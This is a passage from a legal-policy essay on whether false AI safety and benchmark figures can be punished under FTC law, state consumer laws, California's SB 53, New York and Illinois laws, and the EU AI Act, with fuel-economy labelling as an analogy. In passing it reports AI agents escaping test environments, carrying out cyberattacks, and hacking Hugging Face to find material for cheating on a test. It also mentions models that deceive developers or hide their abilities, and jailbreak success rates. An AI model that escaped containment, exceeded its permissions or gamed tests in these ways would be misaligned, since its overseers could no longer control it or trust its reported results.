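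### One jailbreak figure in three places

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of the Nimbus model, tests how well Nimbus resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It runs 5,000 automated attempts, and 40 succeed. It also hires experts, who make another 500 attempts, and 140 succeed. In the system card, Larkfield writes that its safeguards stopped "99.2% of all jailbreak attempts in testing". The share across both tests is 96.7%, and the experts succeeded in 28% of their attempts. The sales team copies the 99.2% into a slide deck for banks, and the chief executive repeats it in an interview.

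| Where the 99.2% appears | An advertisement? | About a specific product? | Economic motive? | Commercial speech? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | Not in form | Yes | Partly | Uncertain, more likely in California |
| Sales deck | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interview | Usually not | Yes | Partly | Depends on the setting |

Larkfield would argue that the system card is a technical report for researchers and regulators. Opponents would answer that banks' security teams read system cards before they buy, and that Larkfield's product page sends customers to the card for safety results. Under the California test, that could be enough to make the card commercial speech. A federal court might instead decide that the card mixes commercial and scientific material so closely that all of it deserves full protection.

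Larkfield cannot rely on the scientific defence because it misdescribed its own data. If it had written "99.2% of 5,000 automated attempts" and concluded that Nimbus was highly resistant, a court following *ONY* would probably have protected the conclusion, even though many scientists would think the test too easy. But losing that defence doesn't make the card commercial speech. If it isn't, someone would still have to prove fraud or find another law that covers the card.

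The sales deck is the easiest case because it proposes a transaction and the figure matters to a bank that wants a chatbot for its customers. The ordinary deception test applies, and after *Eastman*, Larkfield couldn't avoid that test by citing the card. Even the accurate version of the figure could mislead on a slide that left out the word "automated".

If the chief executive quotes the figure in the interview while promoting Nimbus to a business journalist, the remark resembles Nike's press releases, but it looks more like political speech if the subject is whether Congress should regulate AI. An interviewer also chooses the questions and edits the answers, so the company has less control over the result than over an advertisement.

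### Practices as well as advertisements

The FTC does not always need an advertisement to bring a deception case. Section 5 covers unfair or deceptive "acts or practices" in or affecting commerce. Privacy policies are not advertisements, and few people read them before signing up, but the agency has used those words against false ones for decades. In 1998 it charged GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, with misleading users about what it did with their information, and GeoCities settled. Facebook later settled similar charges, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

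The FTC has also acted against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in official schemes for transferring personal data from Europe. These cases may be the closest parallel to a safety document, because a developer that says it follows its own safety framework, or that an outside body tested its model, is also claiming to meet a standard the public can't check.

But a privacy policy tells customers what the company will do with their own data, so a false one affects them directly, while a false figure about bacteriophage research affects few customers that way. Most of the privacy cases also ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the theory. And the broad wording of Section 5 can't override the First Amendment. The International Center for Law & Economics accepts careful deception cases over factual claims in advertising and marketing, but argues that the FTC has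 to separate commercial claims from fully protected speech before it acts.

The center also points out that developers warn users in their terms of service that models make errors. OpenAI, for example, tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Such warnings weaken the argument that developers promise the truth in general, but they protect a developer much less if it publishes a specific error rate. A customer who knows that a model makes mistakes can still rely on a false figure for how often it makes them.

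The FTC looked beyond advertising when it first investigated OpenAI in 2023. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the agency demanded all "advertisements or public statements" about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of OpenAI's products. The FTC also asked for OpenAI's disclosures about limitations and risks, its research into what consumers understood, and its procedures for assessing safety before release. A system card is both a public statement and a disclosure about risks, so it would fall within the request.

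The FTC also drew on the system card for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The card listed "safety challenges", and the agency asked OpenAI about complaints that ChatGPT had caused those harms. A card can become evidence that a developer knew about a risk, which may make developers' lawyers less willing to allow candid cards. But a developer that kept quiet about a known risk could be in a worse legal position. The 2023 inquiry does not appear to have led to any public enforcement action against OpenAI.

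### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Some of the incidents under scrutiny had previously been secret, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

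The FTC sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for records of security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to compel top executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

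Little is public about the legal theory. Curi's unnamed source described the focus as potential consumer protection violations. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed this and declined to comment further. The FTC has not accused either company of publishing a false figure.

The requests would be useful in a deception case. If a developer told customers that it tested its models in secure environments while its own records showed repeated escapes, the FTC could compare the claim with the records. It could also argue that the developer misled customers by promoting its safeguards while omitting known failures.

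The FTC could instead call the conduct itself unfair. It would then have to show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefits outweighed it. An unfairness case does not require a false statement, so the FTC could bring one without deciding whether a system card is commercial speech. But if an escaped agent broke into a company's servers, that company would not necessarily be the developer's customer, and the FTC would have to explain how consumers were harmed. Under either theory, the FTC might rely mainly on incident records and pay little attention to published percentages.

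### Eight states against OpenAI

On the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that the states are suing under consumer protection laws and also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. They mostly allege harm to young users, saying ChatGPT encouraged them to hurt themselves or others.

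The states also allege that OpenAI misled the public into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arkansas argues in its complaint that OpenAI sold the chatbot as safe and suitable for teenagers while it knew of serious risks, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026).

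Florida had sued OpenAI earlier, in June, alleging that the company gave GPT-4o a one-week evaluation and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that, according to the complaint, the company's risk team later called the process "squeezed".

These are allegations, and OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The dispute over testing is easier to settle than the dispute over whether ChatGPT is "safe", because a court can establish how many days the testers had, what they found, and what the company told customers at the time. OpenAI could try to defend the word "safe" as a vague assurance. The reported claims concern general assurances, not a particular benchmark score or failure rate.

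State consumer laws usually have limits too. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, covers deception in connection with selling or advertising goods and services. Iowa could more easily apply it to a statement made to parents about ChatGPT than to a table in a research paper. Announcing the Iowa suit, Attorney General Brenna Bird quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, presents the quotation as a sign of the company's attitude. The quotation contains no claim about the product that Iowa could prove false.

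Some attorneys general apply deception laws to events that involve no advertisement. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act after an OpenAI hacking incident. Alabama had also joined other states in demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it could run them responsibly. Arkansas is asking a court to halt testing of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the company's safeguards work, and is seeking $10,000 for each violation. If Arkansas wins, the order could change safety testing far more than a ban on one misleading statement would.

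### Can a government compel test results?

A government could also require developers to publish test results. That raises a separate constitutional problem, because the First Amendment protects the right not to speak.

The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs. A state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health.

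The Court limited this exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that the exception did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and abortion is a controversial subject.

A California law required large social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce the requirement.

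xAI, which develops Grok, relied partly on the same principle when it challenged a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It also argued that the law would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling is preliminary, but the two laws do differ. A developer can describe where its data came from without explaining what it thinks hate speech is.

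Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), filed comments opposing the FTC's accuracy statement. They think a requirement to publish model cards, which they compare to nutrition labels, might survive a legal challenge if the state tailored it to facts about the product. They are more cautious about requiring developers to publish benchmark results.

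One argument for requiring developers to publish scores is that a score is a fact about the company's own product, so reporting that a model passed 412 of 500 tasks does not force the company to endorse an opinion. The added burden could also be small, because leading developers already publish many such results. Buyers would see more than the tests a developer chose to show them.

The main objection is to the state's choice of test. A state that requires a developer to publish a "bias score" must first decide what counts as bias, and the developer may reasonably disagree. Scores for "reasoning" have the same problem, because benchmarks often lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Partly for that reason, the groups conclude that requiring developers to publish results now would probably raise First Amendment concerns. They expect the case for a requirement to improve if the field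 settles on reliable tests.

The wording of a required statement also affects whether it would hold up in court. In a 2015 case about minerals from war zones, a federal appeals court rejected a rule that would have made companies describe their products in self-condemning terms. A law requiring a developer to state that "140 of 500 expert jailbreak attempts succeeded" would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one requiring "this model is unsafe", at least if the developer could describe the test and explain its objections beside the number.

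If a system card is science or public debate rather than commercial speech, a false figure in it is harder to punish, and an order to publish a figure in it is harder to defend. A state has a better chance of defending a disclosure requirement under *Zauderer* if the requirement is tied to a product on sale than if it demands a general account of a company's views on risk.

In the meantime, the three groups suggest a more modest use for benchmarks, which is to substantiate claims that developers already choose to make. The government would not have to compel any new claims, but this approach has no effect on a developer that publishes nothing.

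### Who can act when nothing is for sale

Suppose Larkfield publishes a research post with an invented figure for how often Nimbus agrees with users who hold false beliefs. The post does not link to a sales page, no one at Larkfield repeats the figure to customers, and the company is not seeking investors. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, does not cover the figure because it does not concern catastrophic risk, and no other AI statute covers it either.

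If a court treats the post as noncommercial, false advertising law doesn't apply. The FTC could call it a deceptive practice, but it would have to show that the figure was likely to affect consumers' choices and then overcome the First Amendment defence. A fraud claim would need someone who lost something by relying on the figure. A researcher who wasted six months building on the figure, or a legislator who cited it in a debate, would probably have no practical claim.

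The law restricts Larkfield least when it lies to the general public about its own model. If it knowingly gave the same false figure to a federal agency on a matter within the agency's authority, that could be a crime. If the false figure were about Rival A's model and Rival A lost customers as a result, Rival A could sue.

Other researchers can try to reproduce a paper's result, and a journal can retract the paper. Neither check works well for a figure that depends on private tests of an unreleased model. Larkfield's staff are the most likely to know if such a figure is false.

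## Laws against false statements about catastrophic risk

Consumer protection law mostly covers figures that help to sell something, and a fraud claim requires a victim. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require neither a link to sales nor a victim, but they cover only catastrophic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union can impose much larger fines, but for what developers tell its regulator, not the public.

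### The text of SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

California's SB 53, in section 22757.12(e), bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their own safety framework. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the act in *California SB 53* (2025).

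The word "statement" can cover a system card, a blog post, a podcast interview or a confidential report to a state agency, because legislators did not limit it to documents or advertisements. California therefore doesn't have to show that a system card is commercial speech before applying the ban, although a developer could still raise the First Amendment in its defence.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

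- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form do not count. Neither does a fall in a company's share value.

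Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. No court has yet decided whether a developer that repeats one false figure in a system card, a blog post and an interview has committed one violation or three.

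The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. A prosecutor might use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws, but I know of no case that has tested this.

### Materiality, good faith and redactions

SB 53 does not define "materially". In advertising law, a claim is material if it is likely to affect a buyer's choice, but many statements about catastrophic risk are not aimed at buyers. A court would probably consider whether the error could change how regulators or the public see the danger. Anthropic published a figure of 13 of 16 participants for its bacteriophage exercise. If the true figure had been 12, the error would hardly matter. Publishing 3 instead of 13 would have made a model that gives real help look almost useless.

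The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Staff who sincerely believe the result of a careless test may still be acting unreasonably, and an executive who privately doubts a well-supported claim is not acting in good faith. Courts usually expect whoever claims an exemption to prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have to show that it met both conditions.

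SB 53 excuses honest mistakes if they were reasonable, which makes it more lenient than the FTC's test for deception, which has no such exception. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to have evidence before making a claim. A developer that correctly guesses its model is safe has made no false statement. If the guess is wrong, whether the statement was reasonable will depend largely on the evidence the developer had at the time.

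Developers may redact documents they publish under the act when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who obtained that version could compare a public claim with the redacted passages.

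Staff who assess or manage these risks may also report a breach to the Attorney General, and SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against them. These staff are often the only people who have seen both the published figure and the test results.

### Figures outside the ban

Most of the figures that developers publish have nothing to do with weapons, autonomous attacks or loss of control.

| Published figure | Does SB 53's ban cover it? |
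| --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | No. It measures paid work. |
| GPT-6 Astra's 4.2% hallucination rate | No. Invented facts are not one of the listed dangers. |
| Astra's 39.0% on the newer ExploitBench tasks | Unclear. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. |
| 13 of 16 participants who said they needed Mythos 5.2 | Probably, because the exercise was a test of biological risk. |
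| OpenAI's finding that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biological capability | Yes. It concerns both the risk and the company's use of its framework. |

A developer would not break SB 53 by inventing a hallucination rate, a bias score or a figure for how often its model encourages self-harm, or by overstating the model's coding ability. Other laws may apply to those figures, especially if the developer uses them to sell the model.

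The ExploitBench row surprises me most. Someone who uses a model to write an attack and then launches it personally is overseeing the model, so a false figure for how much the model helps human hackers could fall outside the ban, even if hackers could use the model to do billions of dollars of damage.

The act's duty to report incidents is narrow too. In July 2026, OpenAI found that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on a test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

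The ban on false statements applies whether or not an incident has occurred. If a developer falsely announced that its models had never escaped a test environment, the Attorney General could argue that the statement concerned the risk of losing control of them.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the hack it asked California to go further and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for signs of serious incidents such as break-ins. Investigators could then check a developer's public statements against the monitoring records.

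### New York and Illinois

New York's ban was different in the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents the act required, according to the National Law Review. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

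New York's amended ban, printed in the State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), copies California's, including the exemption for statements made in good faith. It is broader than the version it replaced because it covers statements wherever they are made, and the state doesn't have to prove that the developer knew they were false. But it no longer mentions omissions, so leaving something out breaks the rule only if it makes a statement misleading.

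New York's penalties also differ from California's, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a print of the amendment, limits the act to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules and consider additional requirements for what developers report or publish. The office could, for example, ask for the details about methods that the STREAM standard lists. California gave no agency a comparable power over what developers publish.

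The ban on false statements in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) is also nearly identical to California's. Developers have to supply summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can verify claims more easily. Large developers will also need annual independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the penalties match New York's and that private citizens cannot sue.

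Illinois's act takes effect at the start of 2027, but large developers will not have to publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028. The ban on false statements about following a framework has no such delay, so a developer that already has a framework, as California requires, can expect the ban to apply as soon as the act takes effect. If all three states sued over the same false statement, a large developer with no earlier violations could owe $3 million.

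A federal law could pre-empt SB 53. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but would leave stronger state laws in place.

### What developers tell the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about an AI model's risks, but it lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

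This rule is stricter than the American ones because it covers "incomplete" information, so the Commission does not have to show that a missing test result made another statement misleading. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to answer.

Developers have had duties under this part of the act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and do not appear to have changed the start date for fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

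The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

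Signatories send the AI Office a model report when they release a model. They explain in the report why they consider the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. They describe their tests and results, including how they tried to elicit the model's best performance. For each relevant test, they include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can see the behavior behind a score. They also include reports from outside evaluators or explain why there were none.

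Like the American laws, the EU code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but it also covers harmful manipulation of people. A misleading claim to the AI Office about how well a model can manipulate voters could therefore lead to a fine, while the same claim to Californians probably would not. The public sees less under the EU rules, because the full report goes only to the AI Office and signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

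### Three statements from Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Nimbus, has revenue above $500 million and trained Nimbus with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 then applies to it in full.

Larkfield writes in its system card that Nimbus "gives no meaningful help with bioweapons". Its testers had two days and asked the model 200 questions about laboratory problems. Nimbus answered 48% correctly, while novices with a science degree average 60%. Six months later, an outside laboratory gives Nimbus the extended tools that Larkfield used for its launch chart, and the score rises to 74%.

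The statement concerns catastrophic risk and is clearly material, because it bears on whether Nimbus needs stronger safeguards. The new result suggests that the statement was wrong. Larkfield's staff probably believed it, so the case would depend on whether their belief was reasonable. The Attorney General would argue that Larkfield used better tools to sell Nimbus than to test whether it was dangerous. Larkfield would answer that there is no agreed standard for how much effort testers should make, and that the tools had added less than three points on coding.

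I think the Attorney General has the better argument, mainly because the statement was so broad. If Larkfield had written that Nimbus scored below novices in a two-day test without tools, the sentence would have been true, and readers could have judged the test for themselves.

In an interview about AI regulation, Larkfield's chief executive then says, "I'm confident we have this under control." The remark is about managing risk, and the ban has no exception for interviews. But it is an opinion that the chief executive may sincerely hold, and an off-the-cuff answer deserves more leeway than a written report. The case would change if the chief executive had read a memo that morning about Nimbus escaping a test environment, because listeners would assume the speaker knew of nothing that contradicted the claim of confidence.

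The ban is also most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge when applied to the interview. A developer could invoke *Alvarez*, the case about the false medal claim. California could point out that its ban covers only material statements about extreme dangers and excuses honest, reasonable mistakes. Two of the justices who voted to strike down the medal law thought a narrower one might survive. No developer appears to have challenged the ban in court.

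Larkfield's third statement is in a risk report. The company's framework requires Nimbus to complete fewer than 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks without human help. Larkfield ran the test four times and got 31%, 34%, 38% and 62%. The report lists the first three results and concludes that Nimbus is below the 50% threshold.

The report is probably misleading even though every number in it is correct, because listing three low scores under the heading "results" leads readers to think there were no high ones. Larkfield could argue that the missing run would not have changed its conclusion, since the average of all four runs is about 41%. But the highest score matters most for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can copy whatever setup produced it.

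Larkfield's second problem is that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the results of risk assessments done under their frameworks. Failing to publish a compliant document is a separate violation, and the good-faith exemption would not help Larkfield because it applies only to the ban on false statements. Larkfield might argue that a summary need not include every run, or that the fourth run was an experiment outside the framework.

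It might also have had a good reason to discard the fourth run, for example if Nimbus had found a file with the answers. Leaving out the score could then be reasonable, but one sentence about the discarded run would have prevented the dispute.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required for such models. The safeguards were meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

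OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

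OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity in them.

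OpenAI may have committed two violations. The first is failing to follow its own framework, which SB 53 penalises without any exemption for good faith. The second is making a misleading statement about compliance. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". That sentence could mislead readers if the framework required the missing safeguards.

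OpenAI has a stronger defence to the second charge, because it published its interpretation alongside the model and readers could disagree with it. To rule on the first charge, a court would have to decide what the framework meant in February. I doubt a court would be generous to a company over ambiguity in rules it wrote for itself, since that would give developers a reason to write vague frameworks and interpret them after each launch.

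The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed by early December. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

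Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer chooses its own safety plan and may change it, but it must publish any change, follow the plan, and not lie about it.

### Whether liability rewards silence

Critics worry that these bans discourage developers from talking about danger at all. Company lawyers will notice that an executive who discusses catastrophic risk candidly on a podcast takes a small legal risk for little gain, and can avoid that risk by never mentioning the subject. The public could then lose some of its best information, since voluntary remarks by staff often reveal what the companies fear. People with unusual views might be most exposed, because a prosecutor could more easily call an unpopular opinion unreasonable.

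Supporters answer that SB 53 also requires developers to disclose information. Large developers must publish a framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A large developer that leaves its risk assessment out of the required report faces the same maximum penalty, $1 million, as one that falsifies it, so honest disclosure is safer than either.

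I find this reply convincing for system cards and risk reports, but it doesn't help with podcasts, blog posts and social media, where developers can still choose to say nothing. It also does little for smaller frontier developers, who only have to publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. However, they have less reason to fear the ban because they face no penalty under it.

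Vague statements may be a bigger problem than silence. A developer can fill a required summary with phrases that are very hard to prove false, such as xAI's claim that its safeguards "curtail a majority of the risk". Publishing a precise number carries more legal risk. New York's office could reduce this problem by using its rulemaking power to require specific details.

The good-faith exemption should reassure careful developers, but they would still have to defend their reasoning to an investigator. The ban also covers exaggerated danger, such as an alarming test result invented to make a model sound powerful. Developers are therefore safest when they report risks accurately rather than overstate them.

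*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Until it does, a dishonest developer runs little risk that anyone outside the company will discover a false figure, so the ban on false statements may burden honest developers most, because their lawyers will check every sentence.

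## Common tests and standard labels: fuel economy and computer benchmarks

California, New York and Illinois forbid some false statements about AI models, but they let each developer choose its own tests. American carmakers have had much less freedom since the 1970s. The government defines the test behind a car's mileage figure and the label that displays it, and the FTC advises on how advertisements may quote the figure. Buyers can therefore compare mileage across every new car in a showroom. Carmakers have still gamed the test, sometimes in ways that resemble what AI developers do with benchmarks.

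### How a car gets its mileage figure

Congress required mileage labels in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the test, but carmakers run most of it themselves:

1. The carmaker measures the car's drag. A driver brings the car up to speed on a straight track, shifts into neutral and lets it coast. The rate at which it slows down reveals how strongly air and tyres hold it back.
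2. The carmaker places the car, often a pre-production prototype, on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that resist the wheels as the road would.
3. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The city schedule covers 11 miles with 23 stops, at an average of about 21 miles per hour. The highway schedule covers 10 miles without stops, at an average of 48.
4. Laboratory staff collect the exhaust and calculate from its carbon how much fuel the engine burned.
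5. The carmaker sends its results to the EPA, which reviews them and repeats about 15% to 20% of the tests at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.
6. A formula turns the results into city, highway and combined figures for the window label. The combined figure gives city driving a weight of 55% and highway driving 45%.

For a long time, most drivers got worse mileage than the label stated. The test dated from an era of lower speed limits, and the drivers in the laboratory never used the air conditioning. From the 1985 model year, the EPA cut every car's laboratory result by 10% for the city and 22% for the highway. This brought the average closer to real driving, but the cuts were the same for all cars, even though cold weather or fast driving lowers some cars' mileage much more than others'.

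The EPA added three tests starting with the 2008 model year: hard driving at up to 80 miles per hour, air conditioning in 95°F heat, and city driving at 20°F. For many cars, the carmaker may estimate the effect of these tests from the original two. City estimates fell by 12% on average and by up to 30% for some cars, while highway estimates fell by 8% on average and by up to 25%. The combined estimate for the Toyota Prius, a hybrid, fell from 55 miles per gallon to 46 without any change to the car.

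The FTC has published a guide to fuel economy advertising since 1975. Advertisers who quote a mileage figure should identify it as an EPA estimate and state whether it is for city, highway or combined driving. They may quote another test, but they should disclose who ran it, how its conditions differed, and what the EPA estimate is. The guide has no legal force, but it describes what the FTC thinks would deceive buyers, so a carmaker that ignores it risks a deception case. Under a similar guide for AI, OpenAI could still have advertised GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but it should have printed the standard score of 62.7% beside it.

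Carmakers get some protection in return. Under federal law, the label's figure is not a warranty, so an owner who gets fewer miles per gallon can't sue for breach of warranty based on the label alone. AI developers might accept a common test more readily if it came with a similar protection.

### Gallons per 100 miles

Miles per gallon is a poor measure of how much fuel a more efficient car would save. Replacing a car that gets 10 miles per gallon with one that gets 20 cuts fuel use from 10 gallons per 100 miles to 5. Replacing a car that gets 25 with one that gets 50 looks like a larger improvement on the label, but it cuts fuel use only from 4 gallons per 100 miles to 2, which is less than half the saving.

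Larrick and Soll (2008) found in *The MPG Illusion* that people tend to judge fuel savings by the difference in miles per gallon, and therefore undervalue replacing the least efficient cars. Since the 2013 model year, the US fuel economy label has also given consumption in gallons per 100 miles, so buyers can subtract one car's figure from another's to find the difference in fuel use.

Some AI safety figures, such as miles per crash or "one error in every 50 answers", have the same flaw as miles per gallon. Going from one error in 10 answers to one in 20 removes 5 errors per 100 answers, but going from one in 25 to one in 50 removes only 2. A company that wants buyers to see the benefit should publish errors per 100 answers, or crashes per million miles.

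Each added percentage point of accuracy removes one error per 100 answers. Accuracy percentages can still mislead, because the same gain in points can remove a small or a large share of the remaining errors. Going from 80% to 90% removes ten errors per 100 answers and going from 98% to 99% removes one, but both changes halve the errors.

The right way to compare accuracy figures depends on the use. A company whose staff check every answer cares about the number of errors, so an improvement from 80% to 90% accuracy is worth ten times as much to it as one from 98% to 99%. For an AI agent that must get 100 steps in a row right, the second improvement matters more. If the steps are independent, an agent with 98% accuracy per step finishes about 13% of the time, and one with 99% finishes about 37% of the time. At 80% or 90%, it almost never finishes. A label for AI would therefore need to state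 which use its error rate applies to, just as the mileage label separates city from highway driving.

### How carmakers beat the test

In 2012 drivers complained that their Hyundai and Kia cars fell short of the advertised mileage, and the EPA checked the figures. The two affiliated companies had to lower the estimates for about 900,000 cars. The average across their model range fell from 27 miles per gallon to 26, and the highway estimate for one version of the Kia Soul fell by 6.

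The error came from the first step, the coasting test. According to the EPA, the companies ran the test in favourable conditions and used favourable results instead of the average of many runs. A benchmark score picked as the best of several attempts has the same bias.

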